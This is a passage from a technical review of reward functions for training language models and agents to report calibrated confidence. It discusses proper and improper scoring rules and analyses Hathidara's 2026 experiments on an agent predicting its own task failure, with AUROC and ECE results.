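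Under the hybrid, accuracy on easy DeepMath questions fell to 33 percent, compared with 53 percent under the correctness reward and 51 percent with the quadratic score added. The hybrid gives no incentive to fail on purpose, but its incentive to succeed is weak. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0 to 40 percent adds 0.40 to the average reward under the correctness reward, 0.16 with the quadratic score added and only 0.09 under the hybrid. The rule with k = 4 that penalizes overstatement falls between the last two, with a gain of 0.12 and an accuracy of 49 percent. The weaker incentive is therefore a plausible explanation for the low accuracy, though only one of the four datasets showed a drop this large.

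### Confidence in an unfinished task

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state, at each step of a long task, how likely it is to succeed in the end. The tasks are simulated household chores (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and shopping online (WebShop). After each attempt, the training program scores the confidence stated at every step against whether the attempt succeeded.

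Hathidara first compared six rewards on recorded WebShop attempts. The quadratic, log and spherical scores were proper. The fourth, an L1 reward or linear score, falls as the absolute distance between confidence and outcome grows. It is improper and favors reports of 0 or 1. The other two rewarded the order of the confidences or the decisions they would lead to.

All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without any confidence reward. The proper rules scored 0.83 to 0.88 and the L1 reward scored 0.84, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. Hathidara concludes that having a confidence reward matters more than its form. That conclusion applies only to how well the confidences rank the attempts, because AUROC would stay the same if a model halved every confidence it stated. Showing whether the L1 reward made the agent overconfident would require comparing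 the runs' ECE.

In the same setting, the method of computing the advantage mattered much more. With a reward for ranking, RLOO reached AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs, and GRPO reached 0.61 and 0.68. Bay and Yearick showed that subtracting the group's average is almost equivalent to using RLOO's baseline, so the gap probably comes from another difference between the two programs.

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts at the household chores. The main reward was the quadratic score plus a "spread term", 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at a confidence of 0.5. Its purpose is to keep confidences from collapsing to 0 or 1. But the sum of the two is no longer proper. Setting its slope to zero gives a best report of

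c = (p + 0.2)/1.4,

so a belief of 0.05 becomes 0.18 and a belief of 0.9 becomes 0.79.

A second version replaced the spread term with a "dispersion" term that rewards distance from the average confidence in the agent's six attempts at the same task. This version is improper too, because the best report is 1/0.6 times as far from that average as p is, in the same direction, but it does not push the average confidence itself toward 0.5. Hathidara also tried "balanced" versions, which give successes and failures equal total weight within each group.

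| Training reward | Mean confidence, all steps | ECE, all steps | ECE, first three steps | AUROC, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.475 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.69 |
| Correct format only | 0.474 | 0.429 | 0.290 | 0.71 |
| Quadratic + spread | 0.161 | 0.115 | 0.051 | 0.76 |
| Balanced quadratic + spread | 0.163 | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.77 |
| Quadratic + dispersion | 0.085 | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.79 |
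| Balanced quadratic + dispersion | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.133 | 0.74 |

All four confidence rewards made the agent much better calibrated without reducing its success rate of about 20 percent. Failed attempts last longer than successful ones, so only about 5 percent of steps belong to attempts that succeed. An agent that always stated 5 percent would have an ECE near zero, and Hathidara warns that much of the improvement came from learning this base rate. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned to predict outcomes. But it had mainly learned to recognize early which tasks it would fail, and it got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

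Over all steps, the results agree roughly with the formulas. If the average chance of success is 5 percent, the spread term should raise average confidence to 0.18, and the agents trained with it stated 0.16. The dispersion term should not raise confidence in this way, and the agents trained with it stated about 0.08. In the first three steps, the success rate was about 19 percent and the formula gives 0.28, but the agent trained on the quadratic score plus the spread term stated 0.19. It had not reached the report its reward favored, so it was better calibrated. Each reward had only one training run, and Hathidara did not train a live agent on the plain quadratic score, so we can't tell from these runs how much either term distorted the reports.

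None of these runs used CVaR or an entropic objective, so the spread term is the closest any of them comes to training a risk-averse forecaster. It would turn beliefs of 0.6 and 0.75 into reports of 0.57 and 0.68, the same as exponential utility with θ = 1 under the quadratic score. If an agent were known to have reached this optimum, its belief could be recovered from its reported confidence c as 1.4c − 0.2. For Hathidara's agent, this correction would help over all steps, lowering the average confidence from 0.16 to 0.03 when the success rate was 0.05. But in the first three steps, it would lower an accurate 0.19 to 0.06.
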